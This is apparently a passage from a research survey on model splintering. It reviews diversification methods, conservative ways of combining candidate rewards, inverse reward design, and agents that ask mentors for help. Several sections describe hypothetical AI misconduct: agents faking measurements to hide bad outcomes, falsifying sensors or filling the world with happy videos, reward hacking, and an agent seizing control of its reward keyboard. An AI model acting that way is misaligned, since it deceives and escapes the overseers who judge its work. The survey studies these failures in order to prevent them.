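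*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on the images of digits above photographs while varying the mix rate. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the number of predictors or the weight of the penalty did not make up for the loss.

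*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, ACE, that encourages only as much disagreement as designers expect. ACE starts with several heads and a lower bound on the mix rate. With twenty faces and a bound of 10%, it selects the face most likely to get "happy" from head 1 and "sad" from head 2, and the face most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about these two faces and leaves the other eighteen alone. It then repeats the selection as the heads change.

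If one head has learned text and the other expression, the two selected faces are the ones whose text and expression conflict, so this part of the loss is zero. But with a bound of 50%, ACE would select ten faces and penalise the correct heads for agreeing about eight of them. Daniels and colleagues proved that, with two heads, the correct pair always achieves the lowest possible loss if and only if the bound for each direction of disagreement is no higher than that direction's true rate.

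Unlike DivDis, ACE also favours confident predictions. In the four-face example, a second head that gave 50–50 answers for both conflicting faces would reduce DivDis's penalty from 1 bit to 0.19, even though the head would have learned a blend of the two features instead of the expression.

Across six data sets with complete correlation, ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10%, but got worse as the mix rate rose. ACE with a bound of 50% did best at mix rates of 50% and above, but did poorly at lower ones. On the original Waterbirds, ACE with a bound of 50% and DivDis both labelled the birds well (92.8% and 91.0% correct), but ACE was much better at finding the other candidate, the background (90.7% correct, compared with 72.9% for DivDis).

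If designers don't know the mix rate, Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with many bounds and choosing the highest one that does not greatly increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic images. However, they chose the cut-off for the increase in loss using the true mix rates and test results, so we don't yet know how well the method would work on a new problem.

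### Tampering with measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on measurement tampering detection, a problem similar to the falsified carbon dioxide readings. A model learns to predict several measurements of what an agent has done. The measurements are accurate in the trusted training cases, but in harder cases the agent may fake them to hide a bad outcome. "The measurements look good" and "the outcome is good" are therefore two candidate extrapolations of the same training data.

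The agent in these tests never tampers when the outcome is actually good, so the candidates can disagree in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. Without new labels, they could also tell which head to keep, because the intended one predicts a bad outcome wherever the two disagree.

About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes. On a task about protecting a diamond in a vault, ACE's AUROC was within 0.01 of the best method's 0.985. On a task with generated stories, ACE did better than DivDis and the simpler baselines but scored below the best method's 0.961. That method learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another. ACE treats the measurements as a single one, so it might still help with an agent careful enough to fake them all consistently.

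### When no unlabelled data separate the features

If text and expression never conflict in the unlabelled data, methods based on disagreement cannot distinguish them. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT approached chance as the mix rate approached zero. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes the same limit for a method in which models biased towards shape and models biased towards texture label unlabelled images for one another. If no images break the correlation, all the labels they assign will be consistent with it.

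The separating images don't always have to show the original categories. In one of D-BAT's tests on digits and photographs, unlabelled images with no cars or trucks still improved accuracy on cars and trucks. Designers can also create the separating images themselves. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* uses an image generator that, at certain stages of training, can produce new combinations of features even though its training images contain only correlated features. The predictors then learn to disagree about the generated images.

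Aligned AI eventually aims to develop a method that can find the ambiguity from a single image, or even from one the system only predicts it will see. This matters for an AI that could fill the world with videos of happy people, because by the time it had seen enough real examples, it would already have started doing so. A harder question is whether the candidates a powerful AI generates would include the right one.

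### More features and meaningless differences

Real concepts usually have more than two correlated features. On the four-picture collages, increasing DivDis from two heads to four raised its accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and Lee and colleagues said the right number of heads was crucial. But Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from more than two predictors on Waterbirds or on a set of household objects, and DivDis got worse as the number rose towards 64. The results are compatible if extra heads help only when the data contain extra features that the network can easily learn.

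ACE has been tested only with two heads. Its loss has a term for every combination of answers in which at least two heads disagree, which means two terms for two heads, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten.

Predictors can also disagree in meaningless ways. Benoit and colleagues proved that for n unlabelled images there can be 2n − 1 predictors, each disagreeing with every other on at least half the images, none of which labels more than half of them correctly. With four images, for example, seven predictors can all differ this much and each label at most two correctly. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough, and the network also needs a bias towards rules that people would find meaningful.

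In practice, this makes the choice of network very important. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best network with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and that performance on a standard image test did not predict which network would work. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. They kept the training data fixed and built two unlabelled sets. On the first, a simple network scored 89.2% and a more complex one scored 56.7%. On the second, the simple network scored 55.4% and the more complex one scored 77.0%.

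Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ACE. Its heads may disagree because of an unrelated feature, as long as they do well on the labelled data. For example, if the new photographs of faces had different lighting, one head might respond to the lighting instead of the expression. Asking a person to label a few images would reveal that this head was wrong but not produce the missing candidate.

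### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers. The language models in Daniels and colleagues' tampering tests had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. One obstacle to testing larger models is the amount of computation needed, which Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, describe as high for the usual approach of training models to disagree on supplied samples. Researchers are still looking for other ways to find models that fit equally well but disagree, and *DIVERSE* (2026) presents a search method.

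Larger models still learn spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that handle both images and text, with 7 billion and 11 billion parameters, on questions involving such correlations. As the training set included more of these questions, both models did better on types of spurious correlation they had not trained on but worse on ordinary questions. Each model still had only one way of extrapolating from its training, which it had to use for both kinds of question.

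## Acting conservatively across candidate rewards

An AI with several candidate rewards can look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. To do this, it needs a rule for turning the candidates' scores into one decision, and the usual rules can lead to different actions even in simple cases.

Suppose a factory AI has two candidate rewards, one that counts red things and one that counts smooth things. Option A is to make one ordinary rube and eleven red furred cubes, which scores 12 for redness and 1 for smoothness. Option B is to make five ordinary rubes, which scores 5 for each.

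### Four rules

- The average multiplies each score by the probability of its candidate (here ½) and adds up the results.
- The minimum counts only the lowest score.
- The soft minimum lies between the two. For scores r₁ and r₂, it is −(1/k) ln[(e^(−k·r₁) + e^(−k·r₂))/2]. A large k makes it behave like the minimum, and a small k makes it behave like the average.
- The sum of logarithms adds up the natural logarithms of the scores, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200.

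| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice | Choice if each smooth thing scores 10 | Choice if both candidates gain 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.5 | 5 | A | B | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | B | A | B |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 1.69 | 5 | B | A | B |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.48 | 3.22 | B | B | A |

With k = 0.1, the soft minimum of option A rises to 5.06 and the AI chooses A, as it would with the average.

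Counting each smooth thing as ten points doesn't change what the candidate values, but it reverses the choice under every rule except the sum of logarithms. That rule's choice stays the same because multiplying a candidate's scores by ten adds ln 10 to both options' sums. Its choice can change, however, if the zero point moves. If both candidates give every option ten extra points, the sums become 5.49 for A and 5.42 for B, and the AI switches to A. Logarithms also require every score to be positive.

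In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong recommends putting the candidate rewards on a common scale before averaging them. Otherwise the AI will put its effort into whichever candidates are easy to satisfy. One method is to divide each score by the highest score the AI could achieve on that candidate. If A and B are the only options, the highest scores are 12 and 5, and the averages become 0.6 for A and about 0.71 for B. Armstrong warns that every standard method of rescaling introduces some distortion of its own.

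### The average or the minimum

Ranking plans by their minimum score across the candidate rewards looks like the safest rule, though it ignores how much is lost under the other candidates. Suppose plan A scores 1 under one candidate and 1,000 under the other, while plan B scores 1.1 under both. An AI using this rule would choose plan B, giving up almost 999 points under the second candidate to gain 0.1 points under the first.

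Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes a more general case for averaging. Anyone who chooses the minimum should have a reason to think it will work better, and can usually build that reason into the candidate rewards. For example, if a world without conscious minds would be worthless whatever else it contained, the candidates should score it that way. The average will then penalise that outcome heavily, while still allowing small risks for large gains. Designers can get many of the numbers slightly wrong without disaster, as long as they include every important variable and know whether each is necessary or merely valuable.

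A commenter replied with an example about landmines. An opponent has placed a few mines among many possible positions, and every route crosses some of those positions. If we could predict their placement, we could choose the route with the lowest average risk. Otherwise, we have to plan for the worst placement, which looks a lot like using the minimum of the candidate rewards. The example seems relevant to AI because a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the situations where its candidate rewards are wrong, much as an opponent would.

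An earlier post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, responded to similar claims by Armstrong, arguing that averaging over uncertain goals does not fully overcome Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. Armstrong accepts that averaging can't help if the candidates omit something important. If they include only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining them will make an AI care about happiness.

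### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that generates candidate rewards from the one the designer wrote and then plans for the worst of them. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Its designer expects only dirt, grass and targets, so the reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava to reach the target.

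Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(a · V).

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and a is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one. The training map has no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives the robot no reason to favour either.

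This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot averages over the candidate rewards. Suppose it assigns equal probability to scores of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing lava. The average is zero, so the robot will cross lava whenever that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample a set of likely rewards and choose the path with the highest worst-case score.

They tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. In the simpler tests, the robot observed the terrain type directly. In the harder ones, it received fifty numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could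 mistake lava for a target.

Another test resembles the red furred cube example. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but some squares in the test registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to these squares if its reward happened to depend on the sensor that registered a target. The cautious robot went to a target that registered on both sensors.

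The robot can take the minimum across candidates for a whole path or for each step separately. Suppose one candidate gives −10 for lava, another gives −10 for mud, and a path crosses one square of each. The worst score for the whole path is −10, but taking the worst at each step gives −20. The stepwise version was much more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has only a sample of candidates. For the whole-path version to work, a single candidate in the sample has to penalize every dangerous terrain.

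Taking the minimum also requires a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. If every candidate gives an action a score of zero, the robot will take that action unless another action scores above zero under all of them. Giving the starting position a score of zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Giving the score of zero to the average behaviour from training instead worked better in the experiments, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map.

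A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little between candidates. This can differ from planning for the worst case. If an AI subtracts the variance of an option's scores from their average, an option that scores 6 and 12 under two candidates gets 9 − 9 = 0, while one that scores 5 under both gets 5. The AI would choose the second option even though the first is better under both candidates.

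The robot in these experiments avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. The candidates were all weighted sums of features, so if the features were the colour values of each square, probably none of the candidates would describe what the designer wanted.

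### When to be cautious

Other designs make an AI cautious without first generating candidate rewards. A quantilizer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the ordinary set. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, the chance that the quantilizer picks a disastrous one is at most one in ten thousand. Lowering q increases the reward but weakens this protection.

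*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that michaelcohen designed with Hutter. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen level β, and then plans for the worst of them. If it has three models with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it uses only the first when β is 0.5 and all three when β is 0.95. It can also defer to a human mentor, and tends to do so when it expects the mentor to do better than its own worst case.

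The post describes an agent that has learned two possible explanations for its rewards. They depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that believed only the second explanation might take over the world to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also considers the first would expect a takeover to make the operators unhappy, so it would instead do something that satisfies them and leads them to press the right keys.

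The agent also has a formal guarantee. For any kind of event up to a certain complexity, a high enough β keeps the chance that the agent directly causes the first such event below any chosen limit. Designers don't have to define the event, so the guarantee could cover catastrophes they haven't thought of. However, an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, and the design requires far too much computation to run.

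Armstrong objects that neither design offers a principled way to choose q or β. The best setting depends on the true reward, which the designers don't know, and a value that is safe in one situation can be disastrous in another. Suppose an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Caution is right if the button launches them, but not if it cancels a launch.

Armstrong suggests that an AI could use splintering to decide when to be cautious. If the same action is best under all the candidate rewards, the AI can pursue it wholeheartedly. If the best action differs between them, the AI should become more conservative, especially if its own actions have separated features that used to occur together. A quantilizer with a fixed q is just as conservative when making ordinary rubes as when making furred cubes.

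This criticism applies less to pessimistic agents. Their β is fixed, but their caution varies, because the worst case is close to the average wherever the models agree. Armstrong's approach improves on a fixed q, but to detect splintering, designers still have to choose settings such as how simple a candidate has to be and how much disagreement is too much, without knowing the true reward.

### Rewarding an AI for keeping features together

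Instead of combining candidates, designers could discourage an AI from entering situations where they disagree. Armstrong's 2020 post offered a "feature-preserving" reward for this:

(max R − R) · log Q(e).

Here R is the original reward, max R is its highest possible value, and Q(e) is the probability the old model gives to environment e. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the result is at most zero. The AI can bring it closer to zero by earning more of the original reward or by staying in environments where Q(e) is high.

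Suppose the highest possible reward is 10.

| Situation | R | Q(e) | Feature-preserving reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 1 in 10 | −11.5 |
| Unusual | 5 | 1 in a million | −69.1 |
| Unusual, with a high reward | 9 | 1 in a million | −13.8 |
| Extremely strange, with the maximum reward | 10 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 0 |

The formula works as intended when the rewards are the same, since the unusual situation scores much lower than the ordinary one. But as R approaches its maximum, the penalty vanishes however strange the situation is. Even with a reward of 9.99, which is below the maximum, the extremely strange situation scores −2.3, better than the ordinary one. This is a serious flaw because an AI could get almost the maximum reward by falsifying sensors or filling the universe with happy videos.

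Adding the logarithm to R as a separate term would keep the penalty. With R + 0.1 log Q(e), the ordinary situation scores about 4.8 and the extremely strange one about −13. But both formulas discourage any large change, including those the designers want. For example, a factory with a million ordinary rubes may be very unlikely under a model of small factories.

One remedy is to let chosen features vary freely and have the AI calculate the probability of the remaining features given the chosen ones. If the number of rubes can vary, a million ordinary rubes carry no penalty, but a single red furred cube does, because red objects in the old model are always smooth. This prevents the formula from penalising useful changes but does not restore the penalty that vanishes at the maximum reward.

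It also depends on which features the designers choose and which others the model contains. Suppose they let the carbon dioxide readings vary because they want them to fall. The AI will have a reason not to falsify the readings only if its model also includes something that normally accompanies a fall, such as lower fuel use.

### Why compromise is often cheap

Armstrong's 2019 post describes a robot that earns a point for every turn it spends on one particular square out of two, but doesn't know which. It gives the left square a probability of 50.1% and the right square 49.9%. If it maximises the probability-weighted average of the two candidate rewards, it goes left and stays there. Moving back and forth would treat the two candidates more equally, but it would waste turns on the square in between. Someone who wanted the robot on the right, and didn't know which candidate it would find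 more likely, would still agree that it should pick one square and stay there.

The result changes if each candidate reward has diminishing returns. Armstrong lets the reward for another turn on a square fall to 1/(ln n + 1), where n is the number of turns already spent there. After a thousand turns on the left, another is worth about 0.13, and the robot does better by going to the right for a while. As long as the robot values later turns a little less than earlier ones, its best plan keeps returning to both squares, however unlikely one of the candidates is.

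Compromise sacrifices little in such cases because taking resources from a candidate that already has a lot lowers its value only slightly. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between two goals, each worth the logarithm of what it receives. Moving from a 99–1 split to 50–50 lowers the first goal's value by about 0.7 and raises the second's by about 3.9. Armstrong thinks many human values are like this. People have no fixed rate of exchange between the *Mona Lisa* and human lives, but Armstrong said on AXRP that most of the rates they might settle on would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

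Goals can also support each other. If another square gives the robot 0.7 points under the left-hand candidate and 0.5 under the other, it averages about 0.6 there and will stay there even without diminishing returns. In CoinRun, an agent can get the coin and then run to the end of the level, which is the idea behind Aligned AI's "prudent" agent.

Compromise can sacrifice a lot of reward if the true reward has no diminishing returns. If the true reward is redness and every red thing is equally valuable, choosing option B over option A in the factory loses seven of the twelve points. The sum of logarithms has diminishing returns whether or not the designers' real goal does.

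### When one candidate is the opposite of another

Compromise becomes impossible if one candidate reward is the negative of the other, because an action that scores x under one scores −x under the other. If both are equally likely, the average is zero for every action, so it can't guide the AI's choice. The minimum is highest when x is zero, so maximizing it makes the AI choose actions that score zero under both. The sum of logarithms is undefined because at least one score is always zero or negative.

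Filan raised this problem on AXRP with the example of a preference that reverses when a blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that conservative combination doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, such as a desire for human flourishing and a desire for extreme suffering. But most candidates are not strictly opposed. Even the goal of maximising paperclips would be easy to reconcile with human flourishing, because the universe has room for plenty of both.

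Armstrong also argued that strange candidates tend to cancel out. If one suddenly reverses a value for no reason, another doubles it, and there is no reason to prefer either. This argument works for the average but not for the minimum. The average of X, −X and 2X is ⅔X, and an AI that maximises it will behave as it would with X alone. Under the minimum, −X can still rule out anything that scores well on X, so an AI that uses the minimum has to exclude reversed candidates in advance.

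Armstrong said that combination was "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it would not always work.

### Paralysis and the choice of candidates

An AI that maximises the minimum across candidate rewards can still act, even when the set of candidates is very large. In the rube factory, an ordinary rube scores one under every weighted sum of the four features, but a red furred cube can score arbitrarily low because the weight on smoothness can be arbitrarily large. The AI will therefore keep making ordinary rubes.

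A conservative AI is likely to become paralysed when it has no familiar options left. Almost everything a powerful AI could do would change the world in some way its training data never covered. If every action has a terrible worst case, the minimum across candidate rewards does little to help the AI choose, and it may default to whatever its designers defined as doing nothing.

But doing nothing can be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway because it can't identify an object may cause a crash, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. A pessimistic agent can defer to its mentor in such cases, but only if the mentor is available and can act in time.

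The choice of plan therefore depends heavily on which candidate rewards are included. One absurd candidate can block a good plan if plans are judged by their minimum score, but if they are judged by their average score, an absurd candidate with low probability has little influence unless its scores are enormous. On AXRP, Armstrong suggested scoring candidates on several criteria at once, including simplicity, not reversing without a reason, and agreement with people's preferences about how their values should change.

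Excluding too many candidates is at least as risky, because the AI might discard the one its designers intended. If all the remaining candidates refer to the video feed, even the most cautious combination of them will ignore the people in front of the camera. A strong preference for simplicity makes this more likely, since what people want is probably more complicated than the alternatives. In 2019 Armstrong said this was probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

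### Evidence from language models

Developers already combine rewards when they train language models, often by adding the scores from one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) showed how adding the scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good enough in each respect, and another has a 45% chance in one and 99% in the other. The usual scores add up to the same total for both answers.

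Wang and colleagues proposed adding the logarithms of these probabilities instead. If the two judgements are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good enough in both respects. That chance is 81% for the balanced answer and about 45% for the other. An answer counts as good enough if people would prefer it to a reference answer, which for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Using probabilities avoids two of the problems with logarithms, since probabilities are always positive and the reference answer sets the zero point.

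Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, gave the harmlessness score diminishing returns above a threshold and doubled the penalty below it. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way and had a larger model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, not counting ties. With the diminishing returns but not the doubled penalty, the model was much less helpful because it often avoided answering.

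These results suggest that diminishing returns can prevent an AI from sacrificing one goal for another. But developers want both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the candidate rewards in model splintering are competing interpretations of a single goal, some of which are wrong.

Ensembles of reward models are a closer match. Each model in an ensemble is a guess at the same human judgements, and researchers have tried using the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes from earlier work that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the models may make the same mistakes on answers unlike their training data.

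*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case approach to Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The method trains several language models, treats each as an independent estimate of the true reward, and optimises the lowest estimate. Before taking the minimum, it adjusts each estimate by a baseline for the same prompt to give the estimates a common reference point.

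In a direct comparison, however, the choice of rule made little difference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and used five reward models to select the best answer. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Selecting by the average score found a correct answer for 12 of these and selecting by the minimum score for 13, and none of the rules tested was clearly better than the average. Using all five models improved on using one by about three percentage points. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the test could have missed modest differences between the rules.

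Afrin and Shihab also explain why adding more reward models has limited value. If J models make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 62.5% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. In one test, four models were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

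Designers cannot detect errors that all the models share from the models' scores alone. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were that much better. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement would not correct this, so the designers would need other evidence about which answers are good.

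## Asking a human when a concept splits

An AI with several candidate rewards can ask a person which one they meant. Asking takes the person's time and delays the work, so it is worth doing only if the answer could improve the AI's choice enough to justify both.

### When a question is worth its price

Suppose the factory AI thinks that counting red things and counting smooth things are equally likely to be the true reward. It has three plans.

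| Plan | Score if red things count | Score if smooth things count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty red furred cubes | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Twenty smooth blue eggs | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Twelve ordinary rubes | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the AI can't ask, its best plan is to make ordinary rubes, a safe compromise that scores 12 either way. With a reliable answer, it can make whichever objects the manager wants and score 20, so asking is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 8 points off the score. If the factory couldn't make ordinary rubes, the best average without asking would be 10, and the answer would add 10 points instead of 8. A good compromise therefore makes asking less valuable.

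Armstrong's measure of splintering gives the same figure. With a weight of ½ on each candidate, its first term is 20 and its second is 12. In general, if the weights sum to one, the measure equals the value of a perfectly reliable answer. This suggests that the loss from asking the human is a natural threshold for the measure.

Real answers are less reliable. If the manager gives the right answer 80% of the time, an AI that follows it will average 16, so the answer is worth only 4. At 60%, the AI will average 12, the same as it would get by making rubes.

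An answer is also worth less if the AI is already fairly sure. Suppose it is 90% sure of redness. It will make red cubes, which average 18, and a perfect answer is worth 2. An answer that is 80% reliable is worth nothing, because even if the manager said "smooth", the AI would still be about 69% sure of redness. It would still make red cubes, which would average 13.8 compared with 12 for rubes.

The manager needs to be more reliable when a mistake would do more harm. If making the wrong objects scored −100 instead of 0, the AI should act on the manager's answer instead of making rubes only if the manager is right more than 93% of the time.

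### Choosing the question

When there are more than two candidate meanings, some questions separate them better than others. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to "rube" meaning red, cube-shaped, smooth or dark. It could show the manager a dark red furred cube, which is a rube under three of these meanings, and the answer would provide 0.81 bits of information on average. A dark red furred egg is a rube under two of them, so the answer would provide a full bit and always eliminate half of the meanings.

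Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose questions in this way. They build on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. Their AI offers the designer a small set of rewards, the designer picks the best, and the AI updates its beliefs and chooses another set. It scores each possible question by

H(answer) − average over r of H(answer | r),

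where H is entropy and r is a possible true reward. The first term favours questions whose answers the AI can't predict. The second removes any unpredictability that comes from the person guessing. If an object were so strange that the manager would toss a coin whatever the true reward was, both terms would be one bit and the question would score zero.

In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She prefers cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a non-stop one for $7, and doesn't notice that her reward has no penalty for flying overnight. Later the assistant books a cheaper overnight flight. Inverse reward design alone would not have prevented this, because her reward shows only which training flight was best. In the active version, she chooses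 between two rewards that would each lead the assistant to pick a worse flight, one in the daytime for $8 and one overnight for $6. She chooses the first, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights and navigating a small grid. After as few as five questions, small sets of rewards led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, even when the sets were random. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results substantially.

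The method cannot learn about a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava. To find out whether a furred cube is a rube, the AI has to show or describe one to a human. Another limitation is that the score measures how much the AI learns about the reward, which can differ from how useful the answer is. Separating "red" from "cube-shaped" is informative, but it doesn't help a factory that can only make red cubes and blue eggs.

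### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The factory AI knows what each plan would score under each candidate, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and trying the wrong one is irreversible, so it needs a mentor who can show it what to do.

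Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor for help and tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable mistake. Small risks add up, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. They proved that in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can both approach zero.

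*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also pursue reward. At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent checks whether the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar situation. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, which helps improve its proposals.

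The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent can observe its whole situation and measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, |μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖, where π(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant.

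Over T steps, the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The average of each per step therefore approaches zero, but very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants, over a million steps an agent would ask on about 3% of them if n is 1 and on about 53% if n is 10. With n at 10, getting down to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ steps. The guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor, so it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes.

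Applied to splintering, the argument depends mostly on the assumption about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. The same applies to a red furred cube and an ordinary rube if the manager would treat them differently. Designers who had such a measure would already know a good deal about which features matter.

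The pessimistic agent that michaelcohen designed with Hutter uses a different rule to decide when to ask. It randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would score under them. It defers to the mentor if that score exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. For example, it defers if the mentor would score 0.7, its own worst case is 0.4 and the margin is 0.2. It also defers whenever its worst case is zero.

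This resembles the value-of-information rule more than a test for novelty, because the agent is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers approaches zero. As in KWIK learning, the proof requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses, which here cover both the world and the mentor.

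### Agents that hand over control

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested letting an agent ask for help in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could let the expert choose its action at any step.

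In five versions of the test, the agent asked an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. It did better in all five than an agent with no help, but it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked better. Asking at random also beat all five uncertainty methods and roughly matched the best detector, probably because it brought in the expert earlier.

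To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues also used the test levels themselves to train policies for when to ask, which designers normally couldn't do. A policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy that saw only the first agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that those features don't represent the coin at all. An agent that has learned to ignore the coin can't recognize a misplaced coin as a reason to ask.

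In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot tasks. The agents had no contact with the expert in training and then faced unfamiliar tasks. Each step under the expert's control reduced the reward by a set penalty, ranging from zero to the average reward for a step. At the highest penalty, handing over the whole task left a total reward of about zero.

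No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several. Policies trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments, so the existing methods often failed to ask at the right time. In 15 environments, those policies did better with access to the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features, which fits the CoinRun result.

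None of the practical methods in these two studies compared candidate goals. An agent that compared "get the coin" with "go right" would detect a conflict as soon as the coin appeared in the middle of a level. Aligned AI's CoinRun agent takes this approach and needs only one bit of information from a person.

### Whether language models ask

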